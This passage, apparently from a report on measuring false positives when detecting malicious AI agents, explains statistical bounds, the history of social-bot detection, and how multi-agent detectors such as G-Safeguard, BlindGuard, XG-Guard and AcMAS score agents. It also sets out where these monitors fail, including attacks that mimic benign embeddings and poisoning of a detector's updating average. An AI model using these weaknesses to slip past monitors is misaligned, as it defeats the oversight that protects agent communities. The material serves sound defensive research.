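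Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, derives a more general version for universities that try to detect AI-written essays. If some benign cases are "near-twins", within a given distance of the malicious group, the false positive rate is at least their share of benign cases multiplied by the difference between the detection rate and that distance. With 5% near-twins, a distance of 0.1 and a detection rate of 80%, the minimum is 0.05 × (0.80 − 0.10), or 3.5%. Garland stresses that nobody has measured the share of near-twins directly. The formula therefore describes a trade-off and does not predict the error rate at any particular university or in an agent community.

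In the earlier example of 10,000 agents, 100 of them malicious, suppose a detector catches 80% of the malicious agents and flags no benign agents except the exact twins. It makes 80 correct flags and at least 396 false ones, so its precision is at most 17%. With a higher threshold that caught only 40 malicious agents, it would still flag at least 198 benign ones, and its maximum precision would still be 17%. Half the flags can be right only if the twins don't outnumber the malicious agents.

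This calculation assumes the twins resemble the whole malicious group. If they resemble only half of it, a detector might catch the other half without flagging any benign agents. It would then need to catch only 60% of the malicious agents with twins to reach 80% overall, and the minimum false positive rate would fall to 3%.

A low false positive rate is harder to guarantee for every benign agent than on average. If the operator guarantees that no benign agent has more than a 1% chance of being flagged, and even one benign agent behaves exactly like the malicious group, the detection rate can be at most 1%.

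Longer observation helps if the two groups differ at all. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the total variation distance rapidly approaches 1 as a detector collects more independent samples from the same source. Suppose malicious agents name Larch in 35% of their answers and ordinary benign agents in 20%. The distance for a single answer is 0.15. Over 400 independent answers, the groups would average 140 and 80 mentions, and a threshold of 108 would misjudge fewer than one agent in a thousand in either group. It would still flag Odile, with its 150 mentions. If a benign agent and a malicious one behave identically, the distance stays at zero however long the operator watches.

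### The record of social-bot detection

Researchers have tried for more than a decade to detect social bots, which are partly or fully automated accounts on social media. Much of this work used Botometer, a tool that scores Twitter accounts using more than 1,000 features of their activity, contacts and language. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017), by Botometer's makers, reported that the tool flagged 15% of human accounts and missed 11% of bots.

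In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested a later version on 4,134 accounts every day for three months. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human, was 0.93 when they compared known bots with US politicians, but only 0.77 with German politicians.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser calculated what would happen if 15% of accounts were bots, using a strict threshold from an earlier study. Across all their data, 41% of flagged accounts would be human. With the German politicians as the human group, this would rise to 76%, and the tool would miss about 90% of the bots. Botometer's makers suggested that some of these politicians used automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians the tool had flagged and found signs of automation in only one. Most of the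 others had been inactive.

In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) examined accounts that a published study of vaccine discussions had counted as bots. They sampled 132 accounts at regular intervals from a list of 197,971, but 11 had disappeared before the check and may have included real bots. Of the remaining 121, they judged that people ran 116 without automation and that the other five were automated but not malicious. The vaccine study had flagged fewer than 4% of about 5.1 million accounts, so its false positive rate must have been low, yet nearly all the flags they checked were wrong.

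Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that the whole field was fundamentally flawed. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) replied in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* that this went too far, because Gallwitz and Kreil had tested only one of many tools. They also objected that public figures, who often have staff to run their accounts, are not typical users, and that Gallwitz and Kreil had changed their definition of a bot during the study. The objection about public figures weakens the results for politicians and other prominent people, but it applies less to the vaccine sample, which came from accounts the tool had flagged in actual use. Cresci and colleagues still consider bot detection far from solved.

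Part of the difficulty is the test data. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays and Schutzman (2023) found that very simple rules using a few features scored almost as well as the best bot-detection tools on most available datasets. The rules relied on patterns in how each dataset's accounts were collected and labelled, and they did poorly on new data. Cresci and colleagues consider it unfair to compare such specialised rules with general tools, but they agree that high scores on known bots do not show that a tool can find unknown ones. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) reports that no public dataset contains manually confirmed bots that run on language models, so there is still no good test for this newest kind.

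Social-bot detectors detect automation, which every genuine agent on Moltbook shares, so their error rates do not apply there. Their errors are still relevant, because they often misclassified as bots people who were unusually active, unusually quiet or new to Twitter.

### Who receives the false flags

In several studies, the errors fell mainly on identifiable groups. When Gallwitz and Kreil tested Botometer in 2019, it flagged 12% of Nobel laureates, 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa as bots. They also found that any new account with a single post scored close to the maximum. Botometer's makers had already noticed errors for very active users, organisations and people who write in several languages.

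Language affects the accuracy of newer tools too. *FATe of Bots* (Ng, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested a multilingual detector on nine datasets. The detector correctly classified 98.7% of accounts that wrote mainly in English and 96.9% of those that did not, so its error rate was more than twice as high for non-English accounts. Two of the datasets have identical accuracy figures, which may be a copying mistake, and leaving one out narrows the gap from 1.8 to about 1.25 percentage points. The figures also combine false positives with missed bots, so they do not show how many more people the tool wrongly flagged.

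Garland explains how such differences can arise without any bias in the detector's design. For each group of benign agents, the false positive rate is at least the detection rate minus the group's distance from the malicious agents. If the benign agents built with one uncommon framework are at a distance of 0.3 from the malicious agents, a detector that catches 80% of malicious agents must also flag at least half of the benign agents built with that framework.

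*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) argues that text detectors may respond to the conditions under which people write, such as a formal style or a rigid template, rather than to the group they belong to. Some groups encounter these conditions more often than others. If a shared template makes a group of benign agents look malicious, the operator can train the detector to recognise the template, which will also help agents outside the group that use it.

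Errors also fall more often on those who resemble a real offender. Wyss (2025), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, studied software that identifies who wrote a text, which platforms can use to find several accounts run by one person. The software showed no bias between demographic groups when the true author was among the candidates. In a further test where mistakes were inevitable, it tended to name people who shared the true author's gender, age or native language. In an agent community, benign agents that share a malicious agent's model or template would face a similar risk.

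An average false positive rate can hide all of this. A rate of 1% could mean flagging 15% of a group that makes up one-twentieth of benign agents, and only about 0.26% of the rest. Setting separate thresholds for groups is one possible response. The imbalance can also grow over time. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that a detector that learns from its own earlier flags may suppress legitimate minority voices. If such a detector had flagged Odile, its next version would learn from Odile's posts as examples of malice.

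## Measuring the false positive rate

A test of the false positive rate needs odd benign agents like Odile as well as ordinary ones. It also needs many agents that are not copies of one another, because a few cases cannot support a claim of a very low rate.

### The unit of count

The false positive rate can be measured per post, per agent or per agent-month (one agent observed for one month). The best unit is the one a flag affects. If a flag suspends an agent, the tester should count agents and also fix the period of observation. A rate per agent-month makes it easy to estimate reviewers' workload. With 9,900 benign agents, a rate of 0.1% per agent-month means about ten false flags a month.

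The false positive rate per post does not determine the rate per agent, because false flags build up over repeated checks. If each of an agent's ten posts has a 5% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag is between 5% and 50%, depending on how often the errors coincide. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows this for monitors that read a language model's internal activity. The tester therefore has to group the posts by agent and count how many agents the detector flags at least once.

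The unit can also make a rate look worse than it is. *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026) describes a detector for attackers who query a company's directory of users and computers. Its developers wanted fewer than one false positive per customer per day, and they chose a threshold with a false positive rate of 8%. These figures imply that each customer produced at most about a dozen benign cases a day. On a busy forum, the same rate would produce more false positives than reviewers could handle.

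### Choosing the benign cases

If the tester asks owners to disclose their agents' instructions and memory files, those who agree may run more conventional agents than those who refuse, so the tester should deliberately add unusual ones. These could include an agent with a fixed favourite product, a new account with a single post, an agent that publishes security flaws, an agent whose owner has just switched its model, and a group of agents that one company updates all at once.

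Adding odd agents raises the overall rate, so the tester should report them separately and then weight the results. Suppose a detector flags 2 of 1,000 ordinary agents and 80 of 1,000 odd ones. The combined rate of 4.1% describes only the test. If odd agents make up 5% of the benign agents in the community, the expected rate there is

0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 8% = 0.59%

If nobody knows what share of benign agents are odd, the tester can give a range for the false positive rate. The rate would be 0.28% if odd agents made up 1% of benign agents and 0.98% if they made up 10%.

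The number of behavioural twins in a test has a similar effect. The interpreter rule that Canale and Soulis tested had 69% precision, but would have had 90% without the three twins. They say their figures describe the test, not a population.

Benign cases also have to resemble those the detector will process in use. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied attacks that plant a false entry, such as an attacker's address, in an agent's memory. When such an attack succeeds, the agent's log records a memory lookup followed by a sent message. A classifier trained on these logs separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.99. But agents in benign sessions also look up addresses before sending email, and the same pattern appeared in 24.7% to 57.6% of those sessions, depending on the model. Leong concluded that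 the pattern could not serve as a detector on its own.

Controls that share an attack's surface features can expose a similar weakness. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on agents that operate a computer. The probe was meant to detect instructions that an attacker had placed in the material the agent reads. It distinguished attacks from clean cases with an AUROC of 0.998, but its AUROC against scrambled controls was 0.489, which is no better than chance. The probe may have learned to detect any added content, malicious or not.

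Labelling mistakes can inflate the measured false positive rate, because a malicious case labelled benign counts as a false positive when the detector catches it. *MalTool* (2026) ran several security scanners on real software tools for agents, which it assumed to be benign. Some scanners flagged 30% to more than 50% of the tools in most categories. To check the labels, two of the researchers inspected 200 flagged tools and found no explicit malicious behaviour, so most of the flags were probably false positives.

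### Communities and models the detector has not seen

If the benign test cases come from the same communities as the training or calibration cases, a detector can score well by recognising the community. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) demonstrated this with probes for malicious prompts. Fomin assembled 18 datasets, many of them entirely malicious or entirely benign, and compared two tests. The first tested the probe on new samples from its training datasets. The second held out each dataset in turn, trained the probe on the others, and tested it on the one held out.

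For a probe on the model Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 in the first test to 0.912 in the second. The false positive rate on emails from the energy company Enron was 0.8% when the training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it included none. The two rates come from different samples of the emails, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

A tester can use the same method for an agent community, leaving out one topic community, one model family or one agent framework at a time. The tester fits the detector and sets its threshold on the rest, then measures the false positive rate on the part left out. This shows what the false positive rate might be when a new group of agents arrives, but it does not test agents that try to evade the detector.

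A held-out case stops being held out once the developer uses it to fix the detector. After correcting Agent Detector's error on the loop of routine commands, Canale and Soulis noted that this case could only confirm the correction. The developer needs new cases to measure the improved detector.

### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose a detector's true false positive rate is *q* and the tester runs it on *n* independent benign cases. The probability that it flags none of them is (1 − *q*) to the power *n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this probability equals 5%:

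(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

If the true rate were above this bound, fewer than 5% of tests would produce no false flags. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n* unless *n* is very small. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this result to a 1983 paper by the medical statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

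| Independent benign cases, with no false flags | 95% upper bound on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A claim of 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 cases. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a figure of 2,995 for errors in reading financial documents, and *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure for false accusations of AI authorship.

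The bound's 95% confidence level describes the method, which gives a bound at or above the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. Mandap and colleagues caution that this does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular detector's rate lies below the bound. The guarantee holds only if the tester fixes the number of cases in advance and does not stop early because the results look good.

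Some papers report two-sided intervals, which have a higher upper limit because they leave 2.5% on each side. For a monitor that flagged none of 75 benign cases, Gao's limit is 4.8%, while the formula above gives 3.9%. The limit of about one in three given earlier for Canale and Soulis's nine workloads was also two-sided, and the one-sided limit is 28%.

Three thousand cases is a minimum, because it assumes the detector raises no false flags. If it raises one, the tester needs about 4,740 cases to support a claim of 0.1%, and if it raises two, about 6,300. Even a detector with a true rate of 0.05%, half the claimed limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without a false flag.

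*KinyaMed* (2026) sets sample sizes for testing a language classifier. With two-sided intervals, 368 cases without an error are enough to show that the error rate is below 1%. But if the true rate is 0.5%, some errors are likely, and the tester needs 2,470 cases for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 1%. If the limit were 0.1% and the true rate 0.05%, the same chance would require roughly 25,000 cases.

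### A test with five benign scenarios

A small test can easily produce a perfect result, as in Arai's *Simulation Study on the Proposed Multi-Agent Backdoor Detection System* (2026). The system has three agents that plan and carry out tasks, and an auditor that checks whether each agent's actions follow from its stated reasoning. It is meant to catch backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular word or situation triggers. In a test of five attacks and five benign tasks, the system blocked every attack and allowed every benign task. Arai described the absence of false positives as evidence of "production-ready accuracy".

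With no false positives in five benign cases, the 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is 45%. A detector that wrongly flags 13% of benign tasks would have an even chance of getting the same result. The detection rate is just as uncertain, since five detections in five attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 55%.

The test included two unusual benign tasks. One requested confidential files for an authorised review, and the other used the phrase "urgent priority", which also appeared in an attack. That phrase raised the auditor's suspicion score to 0.45, compared with 0.10 for ordinary tasks. The task still passed, as the blocked actions scored 0.99, but a larger set of unusual tasks would have shown how often benign tasks like these cross the blocking threshold.

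Arai also reports an average execution time of 0.00 milliseconds. A call to a language model takes far longer than that, so the simulation may not have called any models. Arai acknowledges that the results are preliminary, the attacks were not very diverse, and the system still needs testing in real use.

### Repeated runs are not independent cases

A tester might try to reach 3,000 cases by writing five personas (sets of instructions for benign agents) and running each one 600 times. The runs will differ because language models choose their words partly at random, but each persona keeps the same interests and habits, which often cause false flags.

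Suppose the detector always flags 5% of benign personas and never flags the rest. A test with five randomly chosen personas then has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of including none that it flags, in which case all 3,000 runs would pass. A tester who treated those runs as independent would claim a false positive rate below 0.1% when the true rate was 5%. Results from five personas only support the claim that the rate is below 45%.

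*KinyaMed* has the same problem with sentences generated from a small set of seed phrases, and warns that the effective sample size is closer to the number of seeds than to the number of sentences. Leong's results show how much this can matter. In one experiment, the telltale pattern appeared in none of 141 successful attacks, but these came from only nine configurations. The upper limit on the pattern's frequency was 2.65% when Leong counted each attack as a sample, and 29.9% when Leong counted each configuration as one.

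Personas usually fall between these extremes, with some that the detector flags only occasionally. A common approximation for the effective number of cases is

total runs ÷ (1 + (runs per persona − 1) × correlation)

where the correlation is 0 if runs of one persona are no more alike than runs of different ones, and 1 if they always get the same verdict. With 100 personas, 30 runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth about 194 independent cases. More personas would therefore help much more than more runs. Agents that share an owner, a template or a memory file also need grouping, because one cause may trigger flags on all of them.

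### Rates for separate groups

False positives often occur mainly in one group of cases, so the tester should also report the rate for each group. In one of Gao's tests, a monitor flagged 2 of 75 benign cases, or 2.7%. Both were simulated tasks that used the messaging app Slack, where the rate was 14.3%. Two errors at that rate imply only 14 Slack cases, so the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 43%. The test suggests that the monitor has a problem with Slack tasks, but the sample is too small to show how serious it is.

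Fomin found a wider spread with an LLM instructed to judge prompts as a security analyst would. It flagged 18.9% of benign prompts overall, but 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. An operator who relied on the average would greatly underestimate the false positive rate if most of the community's agents handled email.

Each group needs its own sample. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is at most 1% in each of ten groups, the tester needs 299 cases per group with no false flags, or 2,990 in total. Each bound still has its own 5% chance of being too low. For 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold, the tester can divide the 5% by ten, which raises the requirement to 528 cases per group. The tester should choose the groups before seeing the results, since someone who looks through enough groups will eventually find one with a high rate by chance.

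### Accuracy, precision and F1

F1 combines precision and the detection rate in a single number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

Precision depends on the share of malicious cases in the test, so F1 does too. The table shows one detector, with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, on three mixtures of malicious and benign cases.

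| Malicious share of the test | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 94.1% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 93.5% | 64.0% | 0.71 |
| 1% | 94.9% | 13.9% | 0.24 |

The detector is the same in every row, but its F1 falls from 0.86 to 0.24. Accuracy rises while precision falls sharply, because benign cases come to make up most of the test set and the detector classifies 95% of them correctly. Two papers with different mixtures of benign and malicious cases can therefore report very different F1 scores for equally good detectors.

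F1 also ignores the benign cases that a detector correctly leaves alone. If half the cases are malicious, a program that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67. On the hardest images in *REALIS* (2026), a comparison of detectors for AI-generated images, the detector that ranked second by F1 wrongly flagged 59% of real photographs. Rankings by F1 and by AUROC agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.35.

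### How AUROC can mislead

AUROC is also the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random scores, and it does not depend on the share of malicious cases. But it averages over all thresholds, including many with far more false positives than any operator would accept.

Suppose 5% of benign agents score above every malicious agent and the other 95% score below. A malicious agent then outscores a randomly chosen benign one 95% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.95. To keep the false positive rate at 1%, the operator has to set the threshold among the scores of the top 5% of benign agents, so the detector catches no malicious agents. In a community with 9,900 benign agents, it would have to flag 495 of them before it reached the first malicious one.

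A detector with a lower AUROC can be much more useful. Suppose a detector gives 60% of malicious agents higher scores than any benign agent, and the scores of the other 40% have the same distribution as those of benign agents. Its AUROC is only 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.80, but it catches just over 60% of malicious agents at a false positive rate of 1%.

Gao reports that one monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the information an agent receives. But with a threshold intended for a 5% false positive rate, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack. This may be partly because the AUROC treated each attempt at a task separately, while the threshold applied to ten attempts together.

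In another experiment, Gao trained a monitor to perform well at false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao ran this experiment after seeing the test results, and a similar attempt at a 5% limit made detection worse. The first experiment shows that choosing the detector with the highest AUROC can be a mistake, but it doesn't show that this kind of training reliably helps.

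### Precision-recall curves and detection at a fixed rate

A precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate as the threshold moves. It can reveal the failure that AUROC does not show, but only if the test has a realistic share of malicious cases. For the detector with an AUROC of 0.95, precision never exceeds 17% when 1% of agents are malicious, because the 495 benign agents rank above every malicious one. If half the test cases are malicious, the same detector's precision reaches 95%.

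The detection rate at a fixed, low false positive rate is a more direct measure. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-written text, uses the detection rate at 1% false positives as its main measure because a false accusation can harm the writer. It notes that a detector can have a respectable AUROC and still catch almost no AI-written text at that rate. *WaveDetect* (2026) uses a stricter limit of 0.1% for the same kind of detector. The limit matters even when the AUROC is very high. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 99% for its detector of malicious agents, but an average false positive rate of 5%.

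With only 1,000 benign cases, a false positive rate of 0.1% depends on the one or two that score highest, so one odd agent can change the result greatly. Testers also introduce error if they choose the threshold using the same cases as the final figures. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026), for instance, calculates the accuracy of image detectors at whichever threshold best separates the test images. An operator has to choose a threshold before the new cases arrive, and will usually get less accurate results.

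A false positive rate should also be reported with a detection rate. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent benign cases for setting the threshold, too few to support a limit of even 10% on the false positive rate, so the monitor flagged nothing. Gao recorded this as a refusal to decide, but a less careful researcher could have reported it as a false positive rate of zero.

### What a report must state

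*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a published rate of 0% may not even mean that no errors occurred, if the report omits the number of cases and the rounding rule. For an operator to use a detector's figures, the report should give:

- the unit of count and the period of observation;
- the number of independent benign cases, where they came from, how someone confirmed that they were benign, and which of them were odd on purpose;
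- the number of false flags and the 95% upper bound, both overall and for each group;
- the threshold, the cases used to set it, and any test cases that influenced the detector's design;
- the detection rate at that same threshold, with the number of malicious cases;
- the share of malicious cases in the test, if the report gives accuracy, precision or F1.

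## Detecting from messages, interaction patterns and internal activations

A passive detector judges an agent by its normal activity, without questioning it. It can use the pattern of who writes to whom, the content of the messages, or the model's activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads and writes. Researchers have mostly tested such detectors on small teams of agents that answer a question or carry out a task together. In these tests, a few agents have malicious prompts, altered tools or false memories and lead the others towards a wrong answer or a harmful action. An open agent community is much larger and has no common task, so the results may not apply there.

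### Interaction graphs

An interaction graph shows each agent as a point and each channel from one agent to another as an arrow. On a forum, the operator could draw an arrow from each author to everyone who replies. The detector turns each agent's latest message into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. A graph neural network then combines each agent's embedding with those of its neighbours, so the result describes both the agent and the agents connected to it.

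*G-Safeguard* (2025) trains such a network to identify malicious agents, using staged attack conversations in which each agent is labelled as malicious or not. In use, it scores every agent after each round of messages and cuts the channels of those it flags. The tests covered malicious prompts, tools and memories in teams connected in several ways, including chains and stars. The detector also worked on larger teams without retraining.

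The drawback of G-Safeguard is that it needs examples of the attack to train on. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu et al., 2025) trained it on malicious prompts and tested it on false memories. Its AUROC was 0.60 to 0.64, compared with 0.94 to 0.96 in the paper's main tests on false memories.

Their own detector, BlindGuard, learns only from conversations between benign agents:

1. For each agent, it joins three embeddings: the agent's own message, the average of its neighbours' messages and the average of all messages in the conversation. A small neural network condenses them into one list of numbers.
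2. During training, it picks some benign agents at random and shifts their message embeddings in a random direction. These altered agents stand in for malicious ones.
3. The network learns to place benign agents close together and the altered ones far from them.
4. In use, the detector calculates each agent's average similarity to the agents in the conversation. The lower the similarity, the higher the agent's score.
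5. It flags the three agents with the highest scores and cuts their channels.

BlindGuard detected the unfamiliar attack better than G-Safeguard did, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.79. But when G-Safeguard had labelled examples of the attack, it did much better than BlindGuard.

These results are hard to use because they rely on a rule that always flags three agents. Every test had exactly three malicious agents, but no operator would know that number. In a conversation without malicious agents, the rule would flag three benign ones. In forum threads with eight agents each, it would flag 37.5% of the participants in every thread.

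Miao and colleagues fixed the number of agents to flag because some rival detectors gave nearly every agent a high score, so a simple threshold would have flagged almost all of them. When they tried BlindGuard with an ordinary threshold instead, attacks succeeded more often in three of eight settings and about as often or less often in the other five. But attack success rates do not show how many benign agents lost their channels.

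BlindGuard scores agents by how unusual they are. This is reasonable for a team working on one question, where benign answers resemble one another. On a forum, people's agents have different interests, so the most unusual participant in a thread is often harmless. The score also works only if most agents are benign. If one spammer controls four of the six accounts in a thread, the two benign agents are the outliers.

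### Finer textual cues

A single embedding of a long, mostly harmless message may barely reflect a short malicious passage within it. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces XG-Guard, which examines both whole messages and individual tokens (words or parts of words).

XG-Guard computes two themes for each conversation by averaging the embeddings of all its agents, one from whole messages and one from tokens. It scores each agent by its distance from both themes. Because it recalculates the themes for every conversation, a new topic does not by itself make every agent look unusual. Like BlindGuard, it trains only on benign conversations. The network learns to match agents with the theme of their own conversation and to separate them from the theme of another one.

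The token and message scores can conflict. A few striking words from a malicious agent may pull the token theme towards that agent, so that the benign agents seem to deviate. XG-Guard therefore weights the token scores by their covariance with the message scores. If one score tends to rise as the other falls, the covariance is negative and the weighting reverses the token scores. When Pan and colleagues replaced this weighting with a simple average, the AUROC for attacks through altered tools fell from about 0.99 to 0.48, slightly worse than chance.

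They compared the three detectors on six tests, each with four network shapes. The table gives the range of AUROC across the shapes.

| Attack and test data | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompts, common-sense questions | 0.98–1.00 | 0.75–0.84 | 0.87–0.91 |
| Malicious prompts, academic questions | 0.98–1.00 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Malicious prompts, school mathematics | 0.98–0.99 | 0.56–0.74 | 0.97–0.99 |
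| Altered tools | 0.98–1.00 | 0.80–0.94 | 0.99–1.00 |
| False memories, PoisonRAG data | 0.98–1.00 | 0.76–0.87 | 0.99–1.00 |
| False memories, common-sense questions | 0.95–0.96 | 0.71–0.78 | 0.91–0.96 |

XG-Guard performs nearly as well as G-Safeguard without using labelled attacks, but it too flags the three top-ranked agents in each conversation. The results therefore don't show how many benign agents it would flag at a threshold an operator could use.

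The token scores also help a reviewer see why the detector flagged an agent. In one example, XG-Guard highlighted the phrase "should be accepted as accurate", which a malicious agent had used to push a false answer. It sometimes highlighted punctuation too, because a token's embedding can also reflect the meaning of the words around it. A reviewer could quickly dismiss a flag based only on punctuation.

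Measuring how far a message is from its thread's topic would probably be more likely to catch Odile than Fenwick. Odile brings up Larch, a wallet, in threads about tax, where it stands out, while Fenwick names it when somebody asks about wallets, where it fits the topic.

### Why message embeddings can fail

All three detectors depend on malicious messages having different embeddings from benign ones. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) explains what happens when the embeddings are close together.

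Suppose a detector gives each message a score and accepts it if the score is zero or higher. After training, every benign message scores at least γ. Suppose also that the score changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance between two embeddings. A message at distance *d* from the nearest benign message then scores at least γ − *L* × *d*, so the detector must accept it if

*d* ≤ γ ÷ *L*

If γ is 2 and *L* is 10, the detector accepts any message within 0.2 of a benign one, whatever its purpose.

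Training on obvious attacks can widen this zone. If the malicious examples are far from the benign ones, the detector can separate them without drawing a tight boundary around benign behaviour, and further training tends to raise the benign scores, which increases γ. A detector can therefore do very well on its training attacks and still accept malicious messages that resemble benign ones. The theorem does not establish how common such messages are or how much harm they can do, so the paper tests this with three attacks designed to be less obvious.

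In those tests, a team of agents running Llama 3.1 8B answered 65% of a set of academic questions correctly when no agent was malicious. The less obvious attacks reduced this to 38.8% on average. Accuracy under these attacks was 39.3% with G-Safeguard and 32.6% with GUARDIAN, another detector based on embeddings, so GUARDIAN did worse than no defence. Removing benign messages by mistake may explain part of this. G-Safeguard did help a different model on school mathematics, raising accuracy under attack from 80.6% to 89.3%.

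A stricter boundary would catch more of the malicious messages but also flag honest disagreement. The paper measured the distance between pairs of messages from the same discussion. In two of the three less obvious attacks, messages from benign agents that favoured different answers were further apart than messages from benign and malicious agents. A benign agent that disagrees with the majority could look more suspicious than the attacker.

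Other evidence may still help when only the embeddings are similar, unlike with behavioural twins. Zhang, Zheng and Chen calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible next tokens, then withheld or discounted messages written with low confidence. The Llama team's average accuracy under attack rose from 38.8% to 52.7%.

The confidence signal faded as agents repeated one another. In the first round of the less obvious attacks, confidence scored 0.83 and embeddings 0.60, with higher values meaning better separation. By the third round, without any intervention, the scores had fallen to 0.55 and 0.50. The signals lasted longer in sparsely connected teams, where false claims spread more slowly. This fading is a reason to check agents early, although early checks have less evidence. Low confidence also has innocent causes, such as a hard question, and the paper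 gives no false positive rate for this method.

### How AcMAS reads activations

An agent's activations depend on all the text the model has processed, including hidden instructions that leave little trace in its messages. *When Agents Go Rogue* uses these activations in a detector called AcMAS. A language model has a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for each token. AcMAS takes the last layer's list for the last token of an agent's reply, because that list can reflect all the preceding text.

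The developers first record activations from agents known to be benign. They divide each activation by its length, so that only its direction matters, and average the results:

benign average = sum of the normalised benign activations ÷ number of activations

For a new reply, AcMAS normalises the activation in the same way and calculates

distance = 1 − (normalised activation · benign average)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. AcMAS flags the agent if the distance exceeds a threshold, usually 0.12, which its developers chose using labelled benign and malicious cases.

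Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the benign activations are (10, 0) and (4, 3). Dividing each by its length, 10 and 5 respectively, gives (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which average to (0.9, 0.3). If an agent's activation is (24, 7), it normalises to (0.96, 0.28). Its distance from the benign average is 1 − (0.96 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.3) = 0.052, so AcMAS does not flag the agent. An activation of (3, 4) normalises to (0.6, 0.8) and has a distance of 0.22, so AcMAS flags the agent.

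The paper calls this a cosine distance, though a true cosine distance would also divide by the length of the benign average, which is slightly below 1 here. As long as the average stays fixed, leaving out this division only changes the appropriate threshold.

When agents act in rounds, AcMAS updates the average after each round, using only agents it did not flag:

new average = 0.7 × old average + 0.3 × average of the unflagged agents' normalised activations

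After five rounds of updates, the original average contributes about 17% (0.7⁵). In one test, removing these updates lowered AcMAS's F1 from 0.95 to 0.87. Removing normalisation lowered it to 0.89, and using early layers lowered it to 0.71.

Updating the average carries two risks. A malicious agent that escapes detection enters the average and can gradually pull it towards malicious behaviour, a kind of attack the paper leaves to future work. Benign agents that AcMAS flags by mistake never enter the average, so the average cannot adapt to them, and an unusual benign agent may be falsely flagged in every round.

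### Comparing the three detectors

*When Agents Go Rogue* compared AcMAS with G-Safeguard and BlindGuard on agents that all ran the open model gpt-oss-20b. Five tests covered malicious prompts, tools and memories, with 0 to 40% of the agents compromised. In the test on CSQA, a set of common-sense questions, the malicious text imitated the style and format of benign text and differed only in its misleading content. One such text plays down the link between frequency and pitch so that an agent will deny that hertz measure pitch.

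The experimenters ran each test both with all agents acting in coordinated rounds and with each agent acting when its own task was ready. The second setup is closer to a forum where agents wake on different schedules. The table shows the CSQA results, with the standard deviation between runs after the ± sign. The last column applies the same rates to a community where 1% of agents are malicious.

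| Detector | Timing | False positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Rounds | 0.20 ± 0.33 | 0.82 ± 0.35 | 0.94 | 4% |
| BlindGuard | Rounds | 0.30 ± 0.32 | 0.63 ± 0.33 | 0.82 | 2% |
| AcMAS | Rounds | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.95 ± 0.03 | 0.99 | 19% |
| G-Safeguard | No rounds | 0.45 ± 0.30 | 0.55 ± 0.32 | 0.71 | 1.2% |
| BlindGuard | No rounds | 0.52 ± 0.29 | 0.42 ± 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.8% |
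| AcMAS | No rounds | 0.05 ± 0.02 | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.99 | 16% |

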